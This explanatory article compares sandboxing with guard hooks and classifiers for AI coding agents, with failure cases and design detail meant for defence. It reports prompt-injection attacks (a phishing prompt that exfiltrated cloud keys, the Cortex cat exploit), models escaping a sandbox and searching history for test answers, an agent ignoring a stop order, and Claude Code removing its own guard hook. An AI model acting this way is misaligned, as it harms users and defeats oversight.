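# Sandboxing versus in-place guardrails for AI agents: when isolation is worth its cost

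## What an agent can damage, and two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a web client. An agent can use them to repair software or sort through ten thousand files while its user does something else, but it can also use them to delete the wrong folder or send a password to a stranger.

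People who run agents limit the damage in two main ways. One is to put the agent in a sandbox, an environment where something outside the agent enforces limits on files, network and processes, whatever the agent decides. The other is to leave the agent on the working machine, the computer where the user keeps files, credentials and open connections, and add guards that inspect proposed actions and allow them, block them or ask a person. Most of the public evidence on either method concerns coding agents, which write and test software. Much of it comes from companies that sell these agents, especially Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

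### How an agent acts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop. A program around the model keeps a list of messages, which begins with standing instructions and the user's request. The program passes the list to the model, which returns text. If the text contains a tool call, a request to carry out one action with given arguments, the program parses the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the list and passes the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the number of steps reaches a set limit.

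Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* both use "harness" for the program around the model. If a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, the model might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so nobody can review the sequence beforehand.

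The model has no direct access to the disk. It produces text that the harness acts on, so a check in the harness can block an action no matter how many times the model requests it. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, instructions to the model influence which actions it attempts, but only the harness's rules change what it can do.

The harness acts with the user's authority. Operating systems generally attach permissions to user accounts, and an agent usually runs under the account of the person who started it, as an engineer at Scott Logic, a software consultancy, pointed out in July 2026. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A user starts the agent in a workspace, the folder it is to work in, but a shell command can reach well beyond that folder. The University of Vermont's IT staff warn colleagues in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*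 that an unconfigured Claude Code can reach protected university data and authentication keys on their computers. Scott Logic also warns that a harness with no checks would run any tool call it received, including one that a hacked or dishonest company hosting the model had added to the model's answer.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, sorts the risks by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker.

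Users can ask an agent to do harmful things out of malice or carelessness. Anthropic's examples include a user who tells the agent to bypass a check they find annoying, and a user who tells it to run a destructive command they do not understand.

The model can also do harm that no one asked for. Sometimes it misreads the situation, and sometimes it takes an overeager action, a step that helps with the task but that the user did not authorise. Anthropic reports that its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It also reports that better models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down. An agent that behaves well in a trial may still do harm in real use. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an agent on a small test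 inbox, where it worked as she intended. On her real inbox it began to delete and archive hundreds of emails even though she told it to stop, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

An outside attacker can attack the harness with conventional hacking or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent will read so that the agent follows them against its user's interest. The text might be a web page or a software project's README file. The tool that fetches the text may work correctly and pass every malware check.

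These origins can overlap. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt to run. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The rate comes from one prompt in one company's exercise, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks work in general, but the reason for the failure applies more widely. The attacker wrote the instructions but the user entered them, so a check that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. A sandbox does not depend on that comparison, because an agent cannot send keys that are not in its environment.

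### Likelihood and blast radius

Anthropic splits the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The worst possible damage, given the agent's access, is usually called its blast radius. Anthropic says that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius grows as agents gain abilities and access. By May 2026, it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing the risk this way, but likelihood and damage are separate quantities regardless, and guardrails reduce the first while sandboxes limit the second.

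A guard acts mainly on likelihood. It can take several forms:

- A permission prompt asks a person to approve one action before it runs.
- A rule guard decides by fixed patterns or by parsing the command, for instance by letting every test run through and refusing every upload.
- A classifier guard has a second model judge whether the action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked.

Some harnesses also offer a hook, which runs the user's own program before a tool call. All of these apply before an action starts and do nothing to confine a command once it is running. Scott Logic regards this as their main limitation, because if a guard lets the agent run code that the agent has just written, that code can do whatever the user could do.

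A guard's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. A guard may also fail open, which means the action goes ahead when the check times out or breaks.

A sandbox mainly limits blast radius. It doesn't need to assess whether a command is wise, because it restricts what the command can reach. The operating system, a container or a separate virtual machine can enforce these restrictions, which often include egress control, a limit on the network destinations to which the environment can send data. Anthropic claims that its own sandbox prevents an agent from stealing the user's login keys or contacting the attacker's server, even after a successful prompt injection.

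Some invented figures make the difference plain. For any one kind of failure,

expected loss per task = likelihood × damage.

Suppose an agent attempts a destructive command once in 1,000 tasks, and the command does $20,000 of damage. The expected loss is $20 a task. A guard that misses 20 per cent of these commands cuts the expected loss to $4, but one command still gets through every 5,000 tasks and does the full $20,000 of damage. If the agent instead runs in a sandbox where the command can destroy only $100 worth of files, it attempts the command just as often, but the expected loss falls to 10 cents a task. The size of the worst loss also matters apart from its effect on the average, because a large company can absorb a $20,000 loss every 5,000 tasks, but a two-person firm perhaps cannot.

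The calculation treats likelihood as a fixed number, which is reasonable for accidents but doubtful for attacks, because an attacker can try again. Anthropic reports results for its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time at the first attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

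The distinction between the two methods is also not strict. A rule that removes a tool from the agent limits what the agent can reach, as a sandbox does. And a sandbox may make failures more frequent, because people who trust it stop watching the agent. Anthropic publishes a container set-up for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended.

### One laptop, five failures

A software developer asks an agent to clean up a project on their laptop and get its tests to pass. The workspace holds a day of new code that the developer has not yet committed to Git, the program that records the project's history. The home folder holds SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and keys to the company's cloud account. The laptop also stores a credential for a live database that customers are using. At least five things can go wrong.

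The agent may mistakenly run a recursive delete inside the workspace, which removes a folder and everything beneath it. If that folder is the whole project, the local Git history is deleted too, and the developer loses any work not yet sent to another server, such as that day's code. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before the agent edits it, but these snapshots don't cover files the agent never edited.

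The same delete may also remove files outside the workspace, even when it appears not to. TechRadar reported in September 2026 on a developer who had told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The agent was clearing out an old test folder that contained 614 Windows "junctions", entries that look like folders but point to other places on the disk. The clean-up followed them into the developer's live files and deleted 48,218 of those in under two minutes, along with the stored contents of the Git history. The story relies on a single Reddit post, since deleted, so the figures deserve some caution, but the mechanism is ordinary. The agent was allowed to empty the test folder, and anyone who approved the clean-up by its name alone would have approved the loss as well.

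Or the agent may discard the uncommitted changes. To get back to a state in which the tests passed, it runs `git reset --hard`, which returns the project's files to the last commit. Developers use this command routinely, and it is harmless when there are no uncommitted changes. Here it erases the day's edits to existing files, and Git cannot restore them because they were never stored in it. Whether the command is dangerous depends on the state of the folder, which cannot be determined from the command's text.

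An agent may send a key to a stranger's server, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. The developer may not notice, because nothing on the laptop changes. Restoring a backup doesn't help, because the stranger still has a copy of the key. The developer has to cancel the key and issue a new one, then find out what the stranger did with the old one in the meantime.

Finally, the agent may drop a table in the live database, which deletes a whole set of records at once. Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder said that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab gave the hosting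 company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to that account, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine with the widest permissions that Railway issues. Deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but this protection did not cover the programming interface that the agent used. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to the interface. Railway sells the safeguards that Abdelwahab recommends, but its account of the token is more believable because it reflects badly on the company.

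The laptop in that case held only a credential for the database, not the database itself, but the credential was enough for the agent to reach it. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on the credentials it can access, and can extend far beyond the machine it runs on. Undo features on the laptop don't cover remote damage. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's snapshots cannot reverse actions on databases or other remote systems.

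Isolation would not help equally with all five. If the sandbox contains the real workspace, the agent can still delete the project or throw away the day's edits. Anthropic's sandbox for shell commands, for example, lets those commands write to the working folder by default. To protect the uncommitted code, the developer has to give the agent a copy and bring the results back afterwards. The keys are easier to protect, because the developer can leave them out of the sandbox unless the task needs them. An agent can tidy up tests without the database credential, but it cannot repair the live database without it.

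Isolating an agent takes work. Scott Logic says that moving a development set-up into containers can range from fairly simple to not reasonably feasible. It also observes that agents then need access to source control, issue trackers and other services, until they hold most of the privileges the developer had. Claude Code defaults to the easier option. In recent versions, an interactive session starts with a classifier guard on and the sandbox off. That may well be the right choice for some work. The question is which work justifies the effort of separating the agent from the code, the keys and the database.

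## The case for isolation

Those who favour isolation argue that nobody can predict everything an agent might do, but a user can decide what it can access. Training and classifiers change what an agent tends to do, but the agent can still do anything its access permits. A limit outside the model works the same way whether the agent misread its task, followed an attacker's instructions or obeyed a careless user. Anthropic's engineers advise developers to design the containment first and steer the model's behaviour second.

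Simon Willison, a software developer who uses these tools and blogs about AI, takes the same view in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). He was responding to the release of auto mode, Claude Code's classifier guard. He remained unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". A classifier may block an action once and allow it another time. He wanted his agents to run by default in a sandbox that puts fixed limits on file access and network connections.

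Rule guards are also deterministic, so the case for isolation needs more than determinism. Six days earlier, in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, Willison had discussed an attack on Cortex, an agent made by the data company Snowflake. Cortex treated `cat`, a command that prints files, as safe to run without approval. An attacker hid instructions at the bottom of a README file, and the agent ran a `cat` command with a second command nested inside it, which downloaded and ran the attacker's program. The rule was consistent and still allowed the attack. Willison concluded that he would rather assume a command can do anything its process has permission to do, and set the limits outside the agent layer. This argument is stronger than the one from determinism because a sandbox acts when a command tries to open a file or a connection, so it doesn't have to predict the command's effects from its text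 as a guard does.

Fixed limits also help against an attacker who can keep trying. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded far more often when the attacker had 100 attempts, whereas a sound boundary blocks every attempt. But if the boundary has a flaw, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

### Forms of isolation, from light to heavy

The forms of isolation differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. Programs access these through system calls to the kernel. If an agent's commands use the same kernel as the rest of the computer, a flaw in that kernel may let them escape isolation.

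| Form | What it separates | What it still shares with the working machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox around commands | The files and network that shell commands can use | The kernel, most files for reading, and the harness with its own file tools |
| Container | The agent's view of files, processes and network | The kernel, and any folders the user connects |
| Container with gVisor | The same, plus most of the kernel's work | The host kernel for a small set of calls, the processor, and connected folders |
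| Virtual machine | A whole operating system, including its kernel | The physical hardware, and connected folders |
| Remote disposable machine | The whole computer | Only the code, credentials and connections that the user supplies |

The lightest form of isolation uses controls that the operating system already offers. These come from the built-in Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, from bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program with a restricted view of the machine. Commands still use the developer's installed tools, so there is little to set up. However, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files, the user's hooks and any MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to other services) run outside it. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime applies the same kind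 of limits to the whole Claude Code process.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the running programs and the network, but their system calls still go to the host's kernel. How much a container protects depends on its settings, and one with write access to the user's whole home folder would protect very little. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a hardened container with no external network, a fixed system folder, an account without administrator powers and read-only access to the code. Data can leave this container only through a connection to a program on the host that checks each request.

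gVisor is open-source software that sits between a container and the host's kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles them with its own version of Linux, which its developers wrote from scratch. If a program asks for its process number, for instance, gVisor looks the number up in its own table and makes no call to the host. Some requests do need the host, and gVisor makes a limited set of calls for those. According to its developers, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel to break out, and the two share no code. They acknowledge that gVisor does not stop attacks that extract data through the processor's own behaviour, or the misuse of anything the sandbox has permission to reach.

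A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel, and the processor's hardware enforces the separation. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, even though they offer an alternative. University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a trial by an IT team that uses these products but does not sell them. The team chose small virtual machines over containers because attackers have escaped from containers through kernel flaws. It mainly wanted to protect what its own computers hold, including cloud credentials, SSH keys and access to live systems. The agent can use the current project's folder but not the host's other files. The page is provisional and reports no measurements, so it shows how one customer reasons but not how well the method works.

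With a remote disposable machine, the agent works on a computer other than the user's. Each of Anthropic's cloud sessions, for example, runs in a virtual machine that the company manages, so a destructive command cannot reach the user's laptop unless the user has given the session access to it.

Heavier isolation mainly protects against code that attacks the kernel. The five failures on the developer's laptop required only ordinary access to files, keys and a database, not a kernel attack. Even a virtual machine does not protect a project folder if the user has given it write access to that folder. For accidents, which folders and credentials the agent can use usually matters more than whether it runs in a container or a virtual machine.

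### The path of one sandboxed command

Suppose the developer turns on Claude Code's command sandbox and the agent asks to run `npm test`, which starts the project's tests. We can trace what happens to the command using Anthropic's October 2026 documentation.

The harness checks each tool call against the user's rules. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, most commands then run without a permission prompt because the sandbox limits what they can do. A rule that forbids a command still blocks it, and an attempt to delete a critical folder still goes through the usual permission check.

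A sandboxed command can write to the workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The operating system blocks writes elsewhere. Some files inside the workspace are also off limits, including Claude Code's settings, Git's hooks and the files that a shell runs when it starts. If a command could edit these, it could cause code to run later outside the sandbox.

The limits on reading are much looser. By default, a command can read almost the entire computer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (June 2026) warned that this includes the files that hold Amazon and SSH keys. The user has to block those files by name. The October documentation confirms that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

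`npm test` may start a test runner, which may then start a compiler or a script that the agent has just written. The operating system applies the same limits to all these child processes. This addresses Scott Logic's objection that guards do nothing once a command is running.

If one of the tests tries to download something, it has no direct route to the internet. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network environment with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that forwards network requests. The proxy runs on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox, and checks the name of the requested host, such as `registry.npmjs.org`, against a list of forbidden hosts and a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty.

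The settings determine what happens when a command tries to reach an unlisted host. The harness may ask the developer, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts it needs when it submits the command, and the classifier guard reviews both together. Its approval covers only that command. A stricter setting makes the proxy block every unlisted host without asking. Even for an allowed name, the proxy looks up the address and normally refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the developer's own machine. By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot check the contents, and data can still leave through an allowed host.

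The agent learns about a refusal from the command's output. On Linux, trying to replace a protected file produces the ordinary error "Read-only file system". A blocked web request returns an error from the proxy, and Claude Code adds the host's name. Programs that try to connect without going through the proxy get a plain network failure.

The agent can then ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, a person or the classifier guard decides, or the command runs without review. An existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. By default, therefore, the sandbox is only as strong as the check on these retries. Strict sandbox mode disables the retry, although commands that the user has exempted by name still run outside. Claude Code also defaults to running commands without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, so anyone who relies on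 it needs to change that setting as well.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent could send out any key it can read. Without file limits, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and use it to reach the network.

### Keeping credentials outside

Agents often need to use a credential but seldom need to see it. For example, an agent that publishes code to GitHub needs its requests to be authenticated, but another program can add the credential. Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the sandbox for this. The agent sends a request without the credential, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request.

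Some programs will not start unless they find a key in the usual place. Willison describes a hosted sandbox from the software company Deno that gives these programs a placeholder instead. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to the host for which the user approved it. If a planted instruction causes the agent to send the placeholder elsewhere, the recipient cannot use it. Anthropic has added a similar feature to Claude Code. That feature requires the proxy to decrypt requests so that it can find and replace the placeholder.

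These arrangements prevent the theft of a key but not necessarily its misuse. A proxy that added PocketOS's powerful token to every request would still have let the agent delete the company's database, so the proxy also has to limit what the agent can do with the credential. In Claude Code's cloud version, the sandbox holds a restricted credential that works only with Anthropic's Git proxy. The proxy adds the real GitHub token only after checks such as whether the agent is sending code to the agreed branch (a separate line of work within the project).

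Developers also commonly keep database passwords and service keys in a `.env` file beside the code, so an agent with read-only access to the project can still read them. Anthropic suggests copying only the necessary source files into the sandbox. This takes more care than connecting the whole folder, but it keeps out secrets that the user may have forgotten.

### Three products, three designs

Anthropic uses a different form of isolation in each of its three main agent products, depending on what the agent needs and who uses it.

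The chat service claude.ai writes and runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. No code runs on the user's computer, so the design mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers' sessions apart. It also restricts what Claude can do, because Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to files on the user's computer.

Claude Code has to work with a developer's own files and tools. At first it could read files freely but had to ask permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users became less attentive to these requests, and Anthropic added a command sandbox so that routine work could continue without prompts. The company published the sandbox's source code so that others could inspect it.

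Claude Cowork, a desktop product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine. The only host files in it are the folder the user selected and a settings folder. Login keys stay in the host's password store. The user can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions. Anthropic's engineers warn that such a system must work out where a link leads before it checks whether the agent may use the path. Otherwise a link inside a permitted folder could lead out of it, as the Windows junctions did in the deleted test folder.

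In Cowork's first version, the harness also ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside could grant exceptions. Anthropic later moved the harness out because the whole product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. The agent's code still runs inside, and Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. Tools that Willison released in November 2026 also keep the agent outside the sandbox and run its code inside. Cowork's local MCP servers now run outside the virtual machine too, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

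Anthropic states that isolation should be stronger where users are less able to judge what the agent is doing, and the contrast between Claude Code and Cowork reflects this principle. One of its examples is the command `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. Most developers could work that out, but an accountant probably could not, so asking the accountant to approve it adds a step but little protection. Anthropic regards a mismatch in either direction as a failure, since experts may face needless friction and other users may be trusted too much.

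The principle is sound for people who cannot read commands, but it is a weaker reason to give experts less isolation. Expertise protects developers only if they read the command and know the state of the files it will affect. The developer who lost files through the junctions could have understood the clean-up command and still not known that the junctions were there.

### Fewer interruptions

Isolation can make an agent more convenient as well as safer, because users have less need to approve actions that cannot do much harm. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use.

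Anthropic did not give the number of users, the period or the method of comparison, and its engineers may not work like Claude Code's customers. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before running most commands, except a few harmless ones such as `echo`. Auto mode has since replaced many of those prompts with a classifier, so the sandbox would probably remove fewer prompts today.

The figure measures interruptions, not harm, and a user who turned off every prompt without a sandbox would get an even larger reduction. Anthropic described the reduction as safe but published no comparison of incidents with and without the sandbox. The argument that it is safe is based on how the boundary works.

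### When the user delivers the attack

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude sent an employee's Amazon keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The email looked like a normal request for help, and Anthropic's engineers say a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Comparing Claude's actions with the user's wishes would not have revealed the attack, because the employee had entered the attacker's instructions. Training can teach a model to be suspicious of instructions in a web page, but these came from the user. A permission prompt would have gone to the employee who had just agreed to run the instructions.

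Limits on files and the network would have applied regardless of who wrote the request. A file limit could have kept the agent from opening the file of keys, and egress control could have blocked the upload. A rule guard could also have blocked any command that named the file, as this prompt did, so Anthropic goes slightly too far in calling these limits the only defence that holds in such a case. But an attacker could have asked Claude to write a script that found the file without naming it, and the rule would have missed that. An operating system limit would still have applied when the script tried to open the file.

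Claude Code's sandbox might not have stopped this attack with its default settings, which let sandboxed commands read the Amazon keys. In the manual permission mode, the attempt to contact an unknown host would have produced a prompt, and the deceived employee might have approved it. A user who wants to rule out this attack has to block unlisted hosts without a prompt and keep the keys from both shell commands and the agent's separate file-reading tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox's limits do not apply to that tool.

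The exercise involved only one employee, so it does not show how often people fall for such emails. Even if the 25 runs were independent, the true success rate for that prompt could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Anthropic did not report a matching set of runs with the file and network limits in place. The claim that those limits would have worked is inferred from their design, which is simple enough to make the claim convincing.

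After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack, where someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack messages. The team added distinctive text to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

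## The case for guards on the working machine

People who favour guards point to work that needs real access, such as repairing a live database or sorting out a developer's uncommitted changes. They argue that most failures in this work are honest mistakes, which a quick check can often catch in time. They also argue that people leave a check running if they never notice it, but switch off a sandbox that keeps getting in their way.

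Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". The user has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Scott Logic thinks most people probably already rely on permission rules or a classifier, because these are the easy way to reduce approval prompts.

The evidence about honest mistakes comes mainly from Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager behaviour, but it gives only examples, without proportions. Engineers working on their own company's code may also meet fewer planted instructions than people whose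 agents browse the open web.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and that about 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These figures show that people get rid of interruptions, but they don't measure how often people switch off a sandbox, which interrupts them much less.

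### A rule guard, step by step

Destructive Command Guard (dcg) is a free rule guard that works with Claude Code, Codex and several other agents. Jeffrey Emanuel first wrote it as a Python script, and Darin Gordon translated it into Rust, a faster language. Emanuel and Gordon's *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)* (2026) documents version 0.5.4 and explains how it decides.

dcg runs as a hook. When the agent asks to run a shell command, the harness starts dcg and sends it a short message containing the tool's name and the text of the command. dcg then goes through four stages:

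1. It reads the message and extracts the command. If the agent is calling some other tool, such as the file editor, dcg allows the call immediately.
2. It normalises the command by removing the folder from the program's name, so that `/usr/bin/git` becomes `git`. It leaves the arguments alone.
3. It searches for keywords such as `git` and `rm`, and allows any command that contains none of them.
4. It compares what remains with a list of safe patterns and allows any match. It then tries a list of destructive patterns and blocks any match. If the command matches neither list, dcg allows it.

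The patterns are regular expressions, a notation for describing text. For example, `git\s+reset\s+--hard` matches those three words with any amount of space between them. The basic set has 34 safe patterns and 16 destructive ones, which cover Git and file deletion. More than 50 optional sets, called packs, cover databases, cloud services and other tools.

`git reset --hard HEAD`, the command that erased a day's edits on the developer's laptop, contains `git`, so dcg keeps checking it after the keyword stage. Normalising doesn't change the command, and it matches none of the 34 safe patterns. It does match a destructive pattern called `reset-hard`, so dcg blocks it. In the documentation's sample trace, this takes 12.9 microseconds. The harness also has to start dcg for each command, which adds time, but a person would be unlikely to notice.

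`git checkout -b feature` creates a new branch and destroys nothing, but `git checkout -- file.txt` discards the uncommitted changes to a file. A rule against every `git checkout` command would block both. dcg has the `-b` form on its safe list, so it allows that command without checking the destructive patterns. It blocks the other form, which matches only a destructive pattern.

A search for dangerous text needs a different kind of check. For example, `grep "rm -rf" notes.md` contains the keyword `rm`, but it only searches a file for text and deletes nothing. dcg labels each part of a command by its role, so it can distinguish a program name, which the shell will execute, from a quoted argument to a search tool, which is only data. Here `rm` appears only in the data, so dcg skips the patterns and allows the search. When another program will run the quoted text, such as a short script passed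 to a second shell, dcg extracts the code, parses its structure and looks for destructive calls.

Such context reduces false blocks but doesn't eliminate them. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and its contents without asking, and dcg blocks it everywhere outside the temporary folders. It therefore blocks `rm -rf ./build`, although a build folder usually holds only files that the developer can generate again. *CC Safety Net* (kenryu, 2026), a similar guard, allows such deletions inside the workspace by default and blocks them in a stricter mode, but it always blocks deletion of the whole workspace. Its default interrupts less than dcg does, but it would not save a subfolder of new code that the developer hadn't yet committed.

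### Refusals that carry advice

When dcg blocks a command, it returns a refusal and a reason to the harness. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, Claude receives this feedback so that it can adjust its approach. For `git reset --hard`, the message warns that the command destroys uncommitted changes and recommends running `git stash` first, which saves them so the developer can restore them later. The agent can then stash the changes and continue without waiting for anyone.

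dcg has similar advice for other commands. If the agent tries `git clean`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track, dcg suggests previewing the deletions with `-n`. If it tries to overwrite a shared branch with `git push --force`, dcg suggests `--force-with-lease`, which refuses when the remote copy contains commits the user hasn't seen.

Some of dcg's advice is poor. For `DROP TABLE`, which removes a database table, it suggests `TRUNCATE` if the user only needs to remove the data. `TRUNCATE` keeps the table's structure but deletes every record, so using it on a live customer table would still lose the customer data. dcg's rules for PostgreSQL databases also block `TRUNCATE`, so an agent that followed the advice there would be blocked again.

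A guard sometimes blocks a command that the agent should run. Emanuel found that agents routinely got stuck when a rebase, which replays local commits on top of newer ones, failed partway. The usual way to recover is to discard some changes, but dcg blocked the commands that do this. It now allows them if it finds the files that Git creates during a rebase. If the rebase has finished but left a mess, someone can issue a permit that covers one command and lasts two minutes by default. dcg still blocks `git reset --hard` in both cases. When no rule anticipates the situation, a person can run the command by hand, approve it temporarily with a short code or add a permanent exception.

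### Allowing by default and failing open

Two of dcg's design choices favour the agent's progress over protection. It allows any command it does not recognise, and it usually allows a command it cannot finish analysing. If the whole check takes longer than 200 milliseconds, dcg stops checking and lets the command run.

dcg allows commands by default and blocks only those that someone has thought to list. A new Git command goes through until a developer writes a pattern for it. Emanuel accepts this gap so that the hook never breaks legitimate work. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox instead blocks any host that isn't on its allowed list, which starts empty.

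His main argument for failing open is that a blocked legitimate command is more disruptive than a missed dangerous one. He also wants to guarantee that dcg never becomes a bottleneck, since it runs before every shell command. When an embedded script is too large or malformed for full analysis, dcg still runs a limited search for the most dangerous operations. Users can also set it to block commands when it fails to parse such a script or runs out of time extracting it.

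Elsewhere in the same documentation, Emanuel writes that a few extra confirmations are acceptable but lost work is not. The two statements conflict unless the stricter one applies to commands that dcg recognises and the looser one to commands it cannot analyse.

Whether failing open is sensible depends on what the agent can damage. Let p be the chance that a command dcg cannot analyse is dangerous, D the damage it would do, and C the cost of stopping a harmless command. Allowing it is cheaper on average when

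p × D < (1 − p) × C.

Suppose a false block wastes $5 of someone's time and a dangerous command would destroy work worth $500. Allowing these commands is then cheaper if fewer than about 1 in 100 are dangerous. If the damage could reach $20,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 4,000. The figures are invented, but they show that Emanuel's argument suits a laptop with good backups better than one that holds the credential for a live database. Commands the analysis can't handle may also be more dangerous than average, because they are more likely to be long, complicated scripts.

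kenryu has had to make similar choices. In June 2026, CC Safety Net allowed commands it could not parse unless the user chose a strict mode. It was much less forgiving about its own settings. If it found custom rules in an outdated format, it kept commands blocked until the user converted them. By November, a broken settings file no longer stopped the agent, and kenryu's tool used safe default rules instead. This seems a better compromise, because the basic protection stays on while the user repairs the file.

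The harness can fail open too. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, warns that a hook must end with exit code 2 to block a command. Exit code 1, which programs normally use to report a failure, doesn't block it. Someone who writes a guard that exits with code 1 may believe it works when it is letting every command through.

### What dcg is meant to catch

Emanuel assumes the agent is "well-intentioned but fallible". dcg should catch honest mistakes, but he acknowledges a determined attacker can bypass it. dcg has the same permissions as the agent's harness, with no boundary between them. He recommends using it alongside regular commits, backups and code review.

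He also lists what dcg misses. It examines shell commands, so it misses changes the agent makes through other tools and requests a program sends directly to an online service. If the agent runs a script stored in a file, dcg reads the script's name but not its contents. It also can't detect errors in permitted commands, such as a commit that includes the wrong files.

Emanuel reports that Claude Code sometimes removes dcg's entry without warning when it rewrites its settings file. The agent then works as before, but without the guard. dcg's installer offers to add a check for the entry that runs whenever the user opens a new shell. This helps with the next session but may not help with one already running.

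The five failures on the developer's laptop show roughly how far this protection goes. dcg would block `git reset --hard`, as well as `rm -rf` inside or outside the workspace. With its PostgreSQL rules turned on, it would also block a shell command that drops a table. Its optional rules for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, cover both API requests and the command-line tool. But dcg's basic rules are for destructive commands, so they wouldn't stop an agent from sending a key to a stranger. kenryu's November version blocks access to SSH keys, `.env` files and cloud credentials, both from the shell and from the agent's file tools.

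That is useful coverage for guards that take minutes to install and need no copy of the project. The `git reset --hard` case matters most to the argument, because a sandbox containing the real workspace would have allowed the command.

### A second model as the judge

A rule guard cannot take into account whether the user asked for an action. An agent might run the same command in response to "delete the old release branch" and "tidy up a bit", and the rule would treat both cases the same. A classifier guard can take the request into account, and Claude Code's auto mode is the most fully documented example.

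Most actions never reach the classifier. The harness allows tools that only read or search, along with anything the user's rules permit. It ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code, because many users write these for convenience and they would bypass the check. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

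The guard checks actions in two stages. A fast filter first decides, without reasoning, whether to block or allow an action. Anthropic instructs it to err on the side of blocking, so it flags many harmless actions. When the filter flags an action, the same model reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the filter's work. Limiting the slower review to flagged actions saves computation, but the review also allows a few dangerous actions that the filter alone would have blocked.

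Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. An explanation could mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier. Planted instructions usually arrive in tool results, so leaving those out makes the classifier harder to manipulate. If a web page contains an instruction for the agent to send its passwords to some address, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it does receive the tool call to upload the passwords, which the user did not request.

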